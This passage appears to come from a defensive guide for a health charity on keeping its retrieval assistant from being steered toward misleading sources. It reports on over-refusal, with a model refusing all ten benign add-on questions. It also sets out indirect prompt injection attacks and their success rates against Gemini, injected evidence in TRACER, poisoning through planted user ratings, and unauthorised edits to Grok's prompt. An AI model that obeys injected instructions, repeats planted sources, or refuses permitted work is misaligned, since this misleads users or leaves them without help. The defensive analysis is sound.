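| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts, some on well-covered claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | Claims from a sanctioned Russian foundation | About 17% |
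| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71%, including contested claims |

The Demos figures come from InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), which relays a report in The Observer. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers. One in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, and another 31% used its narratives without mentioning where they came from. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions chosen because reliable coverage was missing. Its figures are therefore a worst case by design and should not be taken as typical of chatbots in general.

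Turmeric's interaction with warfarin is well covered, so a search will usually find a hospital's warning. A new branded capsule may have no independent coverage, in which case every page about it comes from someone selling it. A deployer does not need to know whether one-sided results are due to the seller's actions or to a lack of other coverage.

The Harvard study also shows a milder failure that the charity should look for. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claim, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Linking to a hospital and a shop as sources that disagree about turmeric would likewise make the shop seem more credible than it is.

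### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can make a model less likely to follow hidden instructions by training it on examples of them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks in which an email or calendar entry makes Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker. The Google researchers built varied conversations in which the model reads outside data, then used automated attackers to write instructions that succeeded against it. For each successful attack, they produced a safe answer that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs of attacks and answers and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

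They then let the attackers adapt to the new model. The table gives success rates for stealing a passport number.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points. Training nearly eliminated successful Beam Search attacks, which add strings of random word fragments. It helped far less against TAP, which writes in ordinary language, especially on the calendar tool that the researchers had left out of training. These figures are for the model without the other protections in Google's products.

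A set of attacks written against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say that testing Gemini 2.5 with only these attacks would have led them to overestimate its robustness. A charity that tests its assistant with a list of injections from the internet is making the same mistake.

In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) tested whether resistance to attacks carries over from one kind of input to another. They gave a small open-weight Qwen model a school mathematics problem, let it answer, then showed it false reasoning, a false answer or a command to ignore its work. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer went from right to wrong. Against six versions they had trained to resist attacks in follow-up messages, such attacks succeeded 18% of the time. The same attacks succeeded 53% of the time when the researchers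 presented them as retrieved documents.

Part of that gap existed before any training. The original model gave way to 41.4% of the follow-up messages and 65.5% of the documents. Training on messages more than halved the first rate but barely reduced the second. Mishra and colleagues suspect that a document seems more authoritative than a chat message, but they note that its position and formatting also differ. Deployers can measure the danger better by putting test attacks inside fetched pages, because typing them into the chat window would understate it.

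TRACER, their training method, presents attacks in the form the model will meet in use. It rewards correct answers and sound reasoning after an attack, and adds a penalty for drifting from the reasoning the model gave before it. For each important word in the original reasoning, the penalty is:

ℓ = α · D(p, p′) − (1 − α) · log p′(w)

Here p and p′ are the model's word probabilities before and after the attack, w is the word it originally wrote, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Schuster and colleagues also used. The penalty applies only when the original answer was right and the injected evidence is false, so the model does not learn to keep its wrong answers.

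Training with documents cut the attacks' success rate from 65.5% to 6.1%, while accuracy on unattacked problems stayed around 80%. Rewarding correct answers alone would have left the success rate at 21.3%. Attacks designed around the defence still succeeded 23.8% of the time. Attacks on the same model also succeeded about 26% of the time when they came as a software tool's output or another agent's message. Adding tool outputs to the training lowered the average success rate across all four forms of attack to 13.9%.

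The researchers have published their code, so the charity could in principle train its own model this way. But while the software can automatically tell whether injected evidence is false for a mathematics problem, which has one known answer, an expert would need to label each case for questions about medicines. Until someone does, the method can't easily distinguish an attack from a hospital page that corrects the model's outdated knowledge. On general knowledge questions, the small models resisted injections fairly well but often gave wrong answers even without them.

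### Approved source lists

The charity controls what its software fetches and should start there, because a page that never reaches the model cannot influence it. It can restrict the search to an approved list of sites, such as those of national health services, drug regulators, medical journals and selected hospitals. Chen and colleagues did not test such a list, but they assumed that the attacker could not publish on government, university or other authoritative sites, so a list limited to those sites would have excluded every page they planted.

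The list must name exact addresses, and sites must not be approved on appearance alone. OpenAI uncovered a fake research body, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to work with Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. RBC-Ukraine's *Російський слід у ChatGPT* reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles examined were copies of genuine scholarship, so a volunteer who skimmed the site could easily have approved it. Genuine sites also relay other people's material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Pravda links in Wikipedia, so approving Wikipedia would let in some of the material the list is meant to exclude.

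Restricting the search reduces coverage. Suppose the charity runs 1,000 past questions through the restricted search and 130 return nothing useful. People who ask those questions would get no answer, although a good patient group or a small specialist clinic may have one. Somebody also has to add new sources and remove ones that have changed owner.

GDI suggests the reverse, a maintained exclusion list of sites tied to hostile states. This leaves more sites available and takes less work to set up. But an attacker can register a new address in minutes, and such a list wouldn't include a supplement shop anyway. An exclusion list suits a service that has to search the open web, but a small health charity is better off with a list of approved sites.

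Whoever writes the approved list also decides which organisations the public can hear from in every answer, without changing the weights. If the charity approves a drug company that donates to it and leaves out a patient group that criticises the company, it has steered its own assistant more thoroughly than most backdoors could. The model would still pass the tests in earlier sections, and users could not tell that a source was missing. The charity should write the criteria before it considers any names, publish the list with a reason for each entry, declare its funders, let excluded organisations appeal and record who may edit the list.

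### Removing near-copies

Next, the software should remove pages that repeat one another, before the model sees them. A common method breaks each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one page has 400 runs, another has 420 and they share 380, then J = 380 / 440 ≈ 0.86. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would keep only one of the two pages. This takes very little computing power and deals with the simplest kind of flooding.

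It would not have stopped the most successful attacks on search agents, in which the pages agreed but had different wording. To catch those, the charity has to check whether the sources are independent: whether they share an owner, appeared in the same week or all rest on one study. Chen and colleagues recommend such checks, along with tracing each chain of citations to its origin. Software can help with dates and links, but a person often needs some time to establish who owns a site, while the attacker can add another page with almost no effort.

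Removing duplicate pages can also lose good information. Health services often republish the same leaflet, and software that keeps only the highest-ranked copy may discard the hospital's version and keep a shop's. It should keep the copy from the most reliable publisher. Two nearly identical pages can also differ in a crucial word, such as "not" before "safe", so the software should flag differences in negations and doses instead of silently dropping a page.

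### Separating instructions from content

Before the remaining pages reach the model, the charity should remove whatever a human visitor would not see, including invisible characters, hidden sections and comments in the page's code. This will also remove some useful text. For example, attackers can misuse the labels that describe buttons and images for blind readers, but legitimate sites use those labels to describe dosage charts.

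The software can then mark where each page begins and ends and instruct the model never to obey anything in between. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the protection is weak. Shi and colleagues tried a version called spotlighting, which inserts special markers throughout the retrieved text, and found it only marginally successful. Adding a warning after the retrieved text worked far better, cutting one attack's success on the calendar task to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on the specially trained Gemini 2.5. But that warning was an instruction not to reveal private information, and no equally simple instruction specifies which health page a model should believe.

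Chen and colleagues came closer to that by instructing the model to examine sources, compare them and watch for injected commands. The instruction lowered the success rate of all attacks from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini-3-Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. The charity should test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

The operator should also limit what the assistant can do. If the model can search and write an answer but cannot send messages, open files or change its own settings, a successful injection can corrupt one answer but do little else. These limits also prevent the assistant from booking appointments or sending reminders, but a service that answers questions has little need for either.

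### Checking that a citation supports its claim

The support check from the charity's citation test can also run on every live answer and remove any sentence that fails. This roughly doubles the number of model calls if one check covers the whole answer, or adds a call for each claim if claims are checked separately. The woman who asked about turmeric would wait longer for her answer, and the checker will sometimes delete a correct warning.

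The check does not detect manipulated pages. If the seller's page says that the capsules are safe and the answer repeats this with a link, the claim passes because the cited page supports it. The charity needs an additional rule for claims that could hurt someone, such as requiring two independent approved sources for any statement that a combination is safe. This rule will block some true statements that only one good source has published, which often happens soon after a discovery.

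A model should not check its own answers. On the consumer technology questions, Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1. When an attack succeeded, the models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while an outside model unaware of the attack rated them 0.30. When the attack failed, the two ratings differed by only 0.05. The charity therefore has to run a second model, preferably from another developer, which takes extra memory or costs money.

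### Declining to answer

If no reliable page remains after these steps, the assistant should say that it found no good source and refer the person to a pharmacist. This response suits a data void, where the assistant would otherwise repeat whatever the only interested party has published.

How readily the model should decline to answer depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose the charity judges a misleading answer 20 times as bad as withholding a good one. If p is the chance that an answer would mislead, declining is better when 20p exceeds 1 − p, which means p is above about 5%. For a question about opening hours, where a wrong answer does little harm, the threshold would be much higher. The charity can only estimate p roughly, from the citation test on similar questions.

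A model can also refuse far too often. Chen and colleagues asked models for advice about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real assistant program, and gave them clean search results. Claude-Sonnet-4.6, which had resisted every attack in the main test, gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, Claude again refused all ten, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake every time and supplied the command to install it. Neither model distinguished the real product from the fake one, so a low attack success rate may mean only that a model refuses often.

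Audits can push developers toward the opposite error. NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) counts non-responses as failures, as it does repeated falsehoods, and including them added 10.6 percentage points to the chatbots' failure rate. This scoring makes sense when a reliable debunking exists and the chatbot should have found it, but it penalises an honest non-response when none exists. The charity should separate these cases in its own tests by noting, for each question, whether the fetched pages included a reliable one.

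An attacker can also exploit an assistant that declines to answer when sources disagree. A seller that cannot get its capsules recommended may instead publish conflicting claims until the assistant stops repeating the hospital's warning. Disagreement among pages should therefore not be enough to make the assistant decline. If an approved medical source warns of bleeding and a dozen shops deny the risk, the assistant should give the warning.

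## Controlling who can change the model and its sources

The charity's retrained model, its instructions and its approved source list protect the public only as long as nobody quietly changes them. The company that developed the base model can decide who trains or downloads it, but loses most of that control once copies spread. The charity can control who changes its own system while it runs the assistant. The evidence on developers' controls mostly concerns dangerous misuse, such as help with weapons. One well-documented case involving a deployer was directly about sources.

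### What a developer can control before copies spread

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model without handing over the weights. The provider can check who the customer is, inspect the examples and disable the resulting model. Inspection matters because, as Stanford HAI reported in 2024, training on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service overrode many of a model's safety guardrails and cost 20 cents. According to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, its service rejects training files that contain too much harmful content, in categories such as hate, self-harm and violence, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

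Replies that recommend a supplement seller fit none of those categories. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a harmful training set can look completely harmless. Screening can also block honest customers. In a forum post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer complains that OpenAI refused a file although every example had passed the company's public moderation tool. A health charity could have the same problem if its training replies discuss overdoses.

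Fewer customers will go through such checks at OpenAI, which closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Tessl (2026), a software company's blog, reports that the remaining customers can start training jobs until January 2027, and that Google and Amazon still offer fine-tuning for Gemini and Claude. Customers who move to open-weight models can train them on anything, without a provider checking the examples.

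With a gated download, the developer or hosting site asks for a name and a purpose before releasing the file. This deters casual misuse and leaves a record of who downloaded the model. But Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a 1-in-200 chance of passing the file on, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A supplement seller could also pass the identity check by answering honestly.

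In a staged release, a developer gives a few outsiders access first so that it can fix problems while it still holds the only copy. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the research group Concordia AI, released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026. Approved security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through a programming interface, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework presents this release as a good example, though Z.AI is describing its own product. Once the weights are public, Z.AI has no more control over copies than any other developer.

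Developers could in theory release a model while still protecting its weights, by keeping some layers on their own servers or encrypting the whole model. Casper and colleagues found that neither option is ready. Attackers can reconstruct small hidden portions of a model fairly easily, and methods for running an encrypted model can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the 8 billion in the charity's model.

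Licence terms can forbid certain uses and give the developer grounds to complain to a hosting site or a court, but they have little effect on an uploader whom nobody can identify. China's national cybersecurity standards committee wants model providers and open-source communities to state prohibited uses clearly. However, Tse and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions often disappear when people upload altered copies.

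Training a model to resist tampering gives it protection that travels with the weights, but further training can soon remove that protection. Although developers of such methods often report that a model withstands thousands of harmful examples, Casper and colleagues say that when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that survived thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

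None of these defences was designed to keep a model's source preferences fixed, and it is hard to see how one could. A developer can try to make a model resist learning about weapons because almost no honest customer needs to teach it about them. But the charity has good reason to train its model to prefer hospitals, and a seller would use the same kind of training to make a model prefer a shop.

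### What can replace those controls after release

An earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab relied on controls that work only when users access the model through its developer. Tse and colleagues identify the controls that open release removes and propose substitutes.

| Control the developer loses | Proposed substitute | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on users | Checks by hosting sites and deployers | People can share copies elsewhere |
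| Filters on requests and answers | Removing hazardous material before training; publishing a separate filter with the weights | Retrieval can supply the missing material; anyone can switch the filter off |
| Oversight of how people use the model | Watermarks, tests of a model's ancestry, monitoring of public copies and of abuse on similar hosted services | People can remove the marks, and private copies stay out of sight |
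| Withdrawal of a faulty version | Stricter limits before release and shared incident reports afterwards | Existing copies keep working |

Removing material from the data before training is among the strongest of these defences against misuse, but it would do little about steering. Casper and colleagues report that it works better for whole scientific fields than for simple tendencies such as toxicity, and a preference for one publisher is more like a simple tendency. Shared incident reports would help the charity more, since another deployer may notice a steered model first. Tse and colleagues also conclude that everyone who adapts, hosts or deploys a model needs their own internal controls, because the developer's controls do not come with the weights.

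### How xAI lost control of Grok's instructions

In February 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI added a line to the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, telling it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). Steering Grok away from these sources took one sentence and no training. xAI removed the line after users, who could read the instructions, noticed it and complained. Grok is a hosted model, but deployers of open-weight models write standing instructions in the same way.

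At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an employee made another unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a photograph from a dog show. The change dictated an answer on a political topic and did not concern sources. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI gave an explanation nearly two days later. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI did not say who had made the change.

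xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change them without review. SpaceDaily adds a third remedy, a monitoring team working around the clock. Reviews could catch a rogue employee, and monitoring could shorten the delay before the company reacts.

Neither remedy restrains the company itself. In May, xAI published instructions to Grok that included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." In July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That instruction came from the company, so a rule requiring approval would not have prevented it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how xAI withdrew a directive the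 same week, after Grok produced toxic posts.

Publishing the assistant's instructions helps outsiders object to such decisions, but only if the published text is complete. The programmer Simon Willison found that a sentence xAI blamed for the July posts was missing from the company's published history, which staff were updating by hand. The charity can avoid such omissions by having its website display the same file that the assistant loads. Few large companies publish as much as xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) listed xAI and Anthropic as publishing instructions for their chatbots, and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers.

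### Separate permissions and two-person approval

Five parts of the charity's system can each steer an answer, and one password should not open all of them. A small organisation might divide the work like this:

| Part | Who prepares a change | Who approves it | What the approver checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Volunteer who maintains the assistant | Pharmacist | Every added reply and the links in it |
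| Adapter | The same volunteer | Second technical volunteer | That it came from the approved examples, and its citation test |
| Standing instructions | Communications manager | Pharmacist | Old and new wording, line by line |
| Approved source list | Pharmacist | Trustee with no tie to the source | The written criteria and any funding |
| Search index | Software that follows the approved list | Pharmacist, for any page added by hand | Pages added, removed or rewritten |

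The person who approves training examples has the most tedious job, and skimming is risky. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can plant behaviour that a particular prompt triggers. The charity has only a few thousand past replies, so somebody could hide a damaging batch among them. Approving additions 50 at a time makes careful reading more realistic.

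xAI had a review process and somebody got round it, so a written rule about approval is not enough. The charity's server should refuse to load any version that lacks two recorded approvals, and the person who runs the server should not be able to edit that record. In a charity with three active volunteers this will sometimes delay an urgent correction. One person should therefore be allowed to restore an earlier approved version alone, but not to install a new one.

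Two people can also agree to approve a biased source list, which is another reason to publish the list. The charity should publish the instructions with it.

### Versions and rollback

Each release should have a number that identifies everything affecting its answers. The signed folder already fixes the model, adapter and chat template. The release record adds the standing instructions, source list, search settings and a dated copy of the index. Without these additions, the charity could restore last month's model and still get the same bad answers if the fault was in the source list.

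The charity's compressed model is small, so keeping several old versions takes little storage. A volunteer should practise restoring one, since an untested backup may not work.

Restoring everything can also bring back old problems. Last month's index may lack a new drug warning or contain a page the charity has since removed. The charity should keep a separate list of urgent corrections and withdrawn pages, and apply it after every rollback. If the assistant searches the live web, a rollback can't restore the old search results, so the charity also needs to save the pages used for each answer for a while.

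### How user ratings can change a model

Many assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some developers later train the model on those ratings, which gives the public an indirect way to alter the weights. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user who could only write prompts and click these buttons could plant false information. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then gives a thumbs-up whenever it does. The next round of training makes the model more likely to repeat that statement, even to people who never saw the attacker's prompts.

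The experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight model slightly smaller than the charity's. For each test, the researchers measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a planted answer than to an ordinary one.

| Planted content | Planted and ordinary ratings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 200 and 1,800 | About 5% | 51% to 65% |
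| False financial news | 1,000 and 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 and 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 2,000 and 3,000 | 0% to 3% | 53% |

With 250 to 1,000 planted ratings, the false news generally succeeded 75% to 87% of the time. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed around 60%.

Five times as many ordinary ratings reduced the success of the false news by only 12 points. Real users' ratings might dilute an attack more, because the ordinary ratings in the study came from a dataset Zephyr had already learned, so it had little left to learn from them. The study also covers only one model, one training method and a handful of statements, and it measured multiple-choice answers instead of citations. The paper gives the first starting figure as both 5% and 0.05%, but the increase is large either way.

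User ratings can distort a model even when no one is attacking it. Hilel and colleagues note that OpenAI linked user feedback to the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025. People who hope to hear that turmeric is safe may sincerely prefer an answer that says it is.

A seller who spent 30 seconds on each rating could submit 250 in about two hours, so the charity should never train on ratings directly. It can use them to find answers that need attention. The pharmacist can then write a better reply, which goes through the usual approval for training examples. This gives up most of the convenience of automatic learning. Limiting each visitor to a few ratings would also help, but the charity's users are anonymous, so a determined seller could return under many addresses.

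### Monitoring citations after release

Before each new version goes live, the charity should run its fixed test questions on it with the same saved pages, so that the paired test can show whether the version's choice of sources has changed. The charity should also run these questions on the live assistant every week, in case somebody has changed it without making a release. It should keep some of the questions secret from the people who prepare changes, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

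Fixed questions cannot cover everything the public asks, so the charity also counts the share of citations that go to each website. Suppose each answer has one link, and that over many months a patient-information site on the approved list has received 2% of them. In the latest 1,000 answers it receives 5%, or 50 links instead of the expected 20. If the true share were still 2%, the count would vary from month to month with a standard deviation of:

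√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

A common alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the expected number. Here that is 20 + 13.3, so the charity would investigate at 34 or more links, and 50 is well above that. Even if the 2% came from a single earlier month of 1,000 answers, the margin of error on the 3-point rise would be only about 1.6 points.

Chance would set off this alarm in about 1 in 400 checks. If the charity watches 50 sites that each receive 2% of its links, it makes 600 monthly checks a year and can expect one or two false alarms. Checking every 250 answers instead would give it about a 60% chance of catching the rise in the first week, but would produce about 13 false alarms a year. A volunteer could probably handle that many if each took half an hour.

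Breaking the same links down by topic shows where the rise comes from:

| Answers | Links to the site before | Links to the site now |
|---|---|---|
| 60 about supplements taken with medicines | 3 (5%) | 29 (48%) |
| 940 about everything else | 17 (1.8%) | 21 (2.2%) |
| All 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 50 (5%) |

An alarm for the supplement questions alone would sound at 9 links. If the other topics were unchanged, the site would then have only 26 links in total, too few to set off the general alarm. The charity should therefore set separate thresholds for its riskiest topics.

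It also needs alarms for falls, because a model that someone has trained to disparage hospitals may spread its links over a dozen other sites without any one site's figure rising enough to attract attention. As with new versions of the model, the charity should compare each month's figures with those from a fixed starting period as well as the previous month, to catch a slow rise.

These records can expose what people have asked about their health. The charity needs only the topic, the website and the version number for the monthly counts. It needs full questions and saved pages to investigate an alarm, but it can delete them after a few weeks.

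### Who is told when the alarm sounds

A model may link to a site more often even if no one has steered it. The site may have published a good new leaflet, or a news story may have prompted more questions that the site answers well. The charity can test the previous release on the 60 saved supplement questions and their pages. If that release also cites the site 29 times, the pages or the questions caused the rise, and the charity should check whether the site has a new owner.

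Suppose instead that the previous release cites the site only 4 times. The charity then restores the old instructions, source list and adapter one at a time. If restoring the adapter alone brings the number of citations back down, the volunteer searches the newest training examples and may find, say, 40 replies that all link to the site.

Without waiting for that result, the volunteer on duty should copy the faulty release and its logs somewhere safe and restore the previous release as soon as it gives clearly better answers. The pharmacist then reads the 29 answers. If any left out the warning about bleeding, the charity writes to everyone whose contact details it has and, because most of the people affected will be anonymous, also puts a correction on its website.

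The charity should tell the director and trustees the same day, along with whoever supplied the 40 replies, unless that person is under suspicion. The law may also require a report to a regulator. If the fault had been in a downloaded model, the charity would also need to tell the uploader, the developer of the base model and the site that hosts the file. Its report to them should include the file's digest so that any other organisations running the same model can check their copies.

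## What the law requires, and the dispute over open release

The charity adopted most of its tests and approvals voluntarily. AI laws would require few of them, because their duties usually depend on how much computing power went into a model, what people use it for, or how much its developer earns. Someone can steer a model toward a supplement seller without changing any of these. Lawmakers mostly had other dangers in mind, so applying their rules to source steering takes some interpretation.

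### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the market under their own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If a developer uploads such a model to a site like Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not the site.

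Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the dangers specific to the most advanced models). As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token in the training text. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's Llama 3.1 was, that gives:

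6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

One third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose the unknown uploader trained the charity's medical version on 50 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸

| Training | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times as much |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | Equal |
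| Medical fine-tune | 50 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 100,000 times less |
| 100 poisoned examples of 500 tokens each | 50,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 100 million times less |

The last row is about the scale of the poisoning that made a medical adapter recommend an attacker's drug. Microsoft's edit to fewer than ten neurons involved no retraining. The amount of computing power used to change a model is therefore almost useless as a guide to whether the change steers it toward misleading sources. The underlying legal test is no better, because a model that switches from citing hospitals to citing shops may remain just as general and capable.

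If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. The medical fine-tune would still be about 14,000 times below the lower threshold.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission expects to revise them as the technology changes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's text. The later date may be a mistake, but anyone near the threshold should check for a newer version.

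A deployer can also become a provider without training anything. Some developers release a model outside the EU and clearly exclude its use in the EU. If an organisation still builds that model into a service for people in the EU, the Commission considers the organisation the model's provider. The charity should check the base model's licence for such an exclusion before it starts work.

### Why the threshold is so high

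The best argument for the threshold is that a lower one would put heavy duties on many people who have done nothing risky. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If every fine-tune made its maker a provider, a student who taught a model to write in Welsh would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that this lets most developers build on existing models without excessive burden.

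A relative threshold also treats small and large models alike. Training on the same text takes ten times as much computing power for a model with ten times as many parameters, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed limit with less text. The Commission chose computing power partly because modifiers can estimate it fairly easily, whereas no agreed test exists for a change in source preferences.

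A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data. The charity would most like to have this information about its medical model. But lowering the threshold by a factor of 100,000 to obtain it would not be worthwhile, because the requirement would then apply to nearly every hobbyist, and someone who planted a preference on purpose could still leave it out of the documentation.

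### What open-source providers still owe

The AI Act exempts some open-source providers from giving technical documentation to regulators and to the organisations that build on their models. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that bans commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify. The provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access, or if it hosts the model only on its own site and shows advertisements there. It may verify users' identities and restrict especially dangerous uses if the rules are proportionate and do not discriminate unfairly.

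Under this exemption, the freer a model's licence, the fewer documents deployers can demand. The Manhattan Institute found that 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters carried the very permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones. The exemption may therefore cover a larger share of Chinese models, even though deployers might particularly want to know how those were trained.

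Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the content used for training. The summary could help the charity a little. If it were detailed enough, it might show whether most of a model's health material came from supplement shops, but it probably wouldn't reveal a hundred slanted examples among the rest.

### High-risk uses, transparency and the dates

The AI Act's strictest rules for applications cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help judges research the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these rules. The rules matter for source steering because they require providers to take suitable measures against attacks, including poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained models. A clear example of such an attack would be a stranger training a court's research assistant to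 favour one side's publications.

The charity's assistant probably falls outside these rules if it only gives general information. If the charity intends it to guide an individual's treatment, EU law may treat it as a medical device, and many medical devices that contain AI will count as high-risk. The charity should decide what the assistant is for, and say so on its website, before adding features such as personal dosing advice.

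| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on certain harmful manipulation; staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers; transparency duties for chatbots and generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
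| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and the courts |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

High-risk systems put on the market before the rules for them apply are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. It is unclear whether a new adapter would count as a significant change. The amendments also allow fines for companies that breach the Act's requirement to cooperate with others in a high-risk system's supply chain.

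The transparency duties already apply to the charity if it offers the assistant in the EU. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* explains that organisations that run chatbots had to comply from August 2026, apart from the short delay for marking by older systems. An organisation that builds a model into a service can be the provider of that service without being the provider of the model. The charity therefore must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system and that software can recognise the assistant's text as machine-generated. An assistant can meet both requirements and still steer every user to the same shop.

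The Act's ban on manipulation is more relevant. It prohibits selling or using a system that employs purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could make a reasonable case against a seller who trained a model to hide the bleeding risk from people who take warfarin. A mild preference for one good publisher over another would not violate the ban, and an accidental bias would probably not be "purposeful".

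A European Union amendment now lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as people's questions about their health, in exceptional cases to detect and correct biases likely to affect health and safety. The charity could arguably use this permission to investigate a preference for unreliable health pages. However, the charity would have to show that invented or anonymised questions would not be enough, keep the data from outsiders and delete it after correcting the bias. The citation test uses a fixed set of questions that the charity can strip of personal details, so the charity would rarely need the permission.

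The European Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with model providers and expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This approach is hard to use with people who upload models anonymously, because the office may not know whom to contact.

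### US federal and state rules

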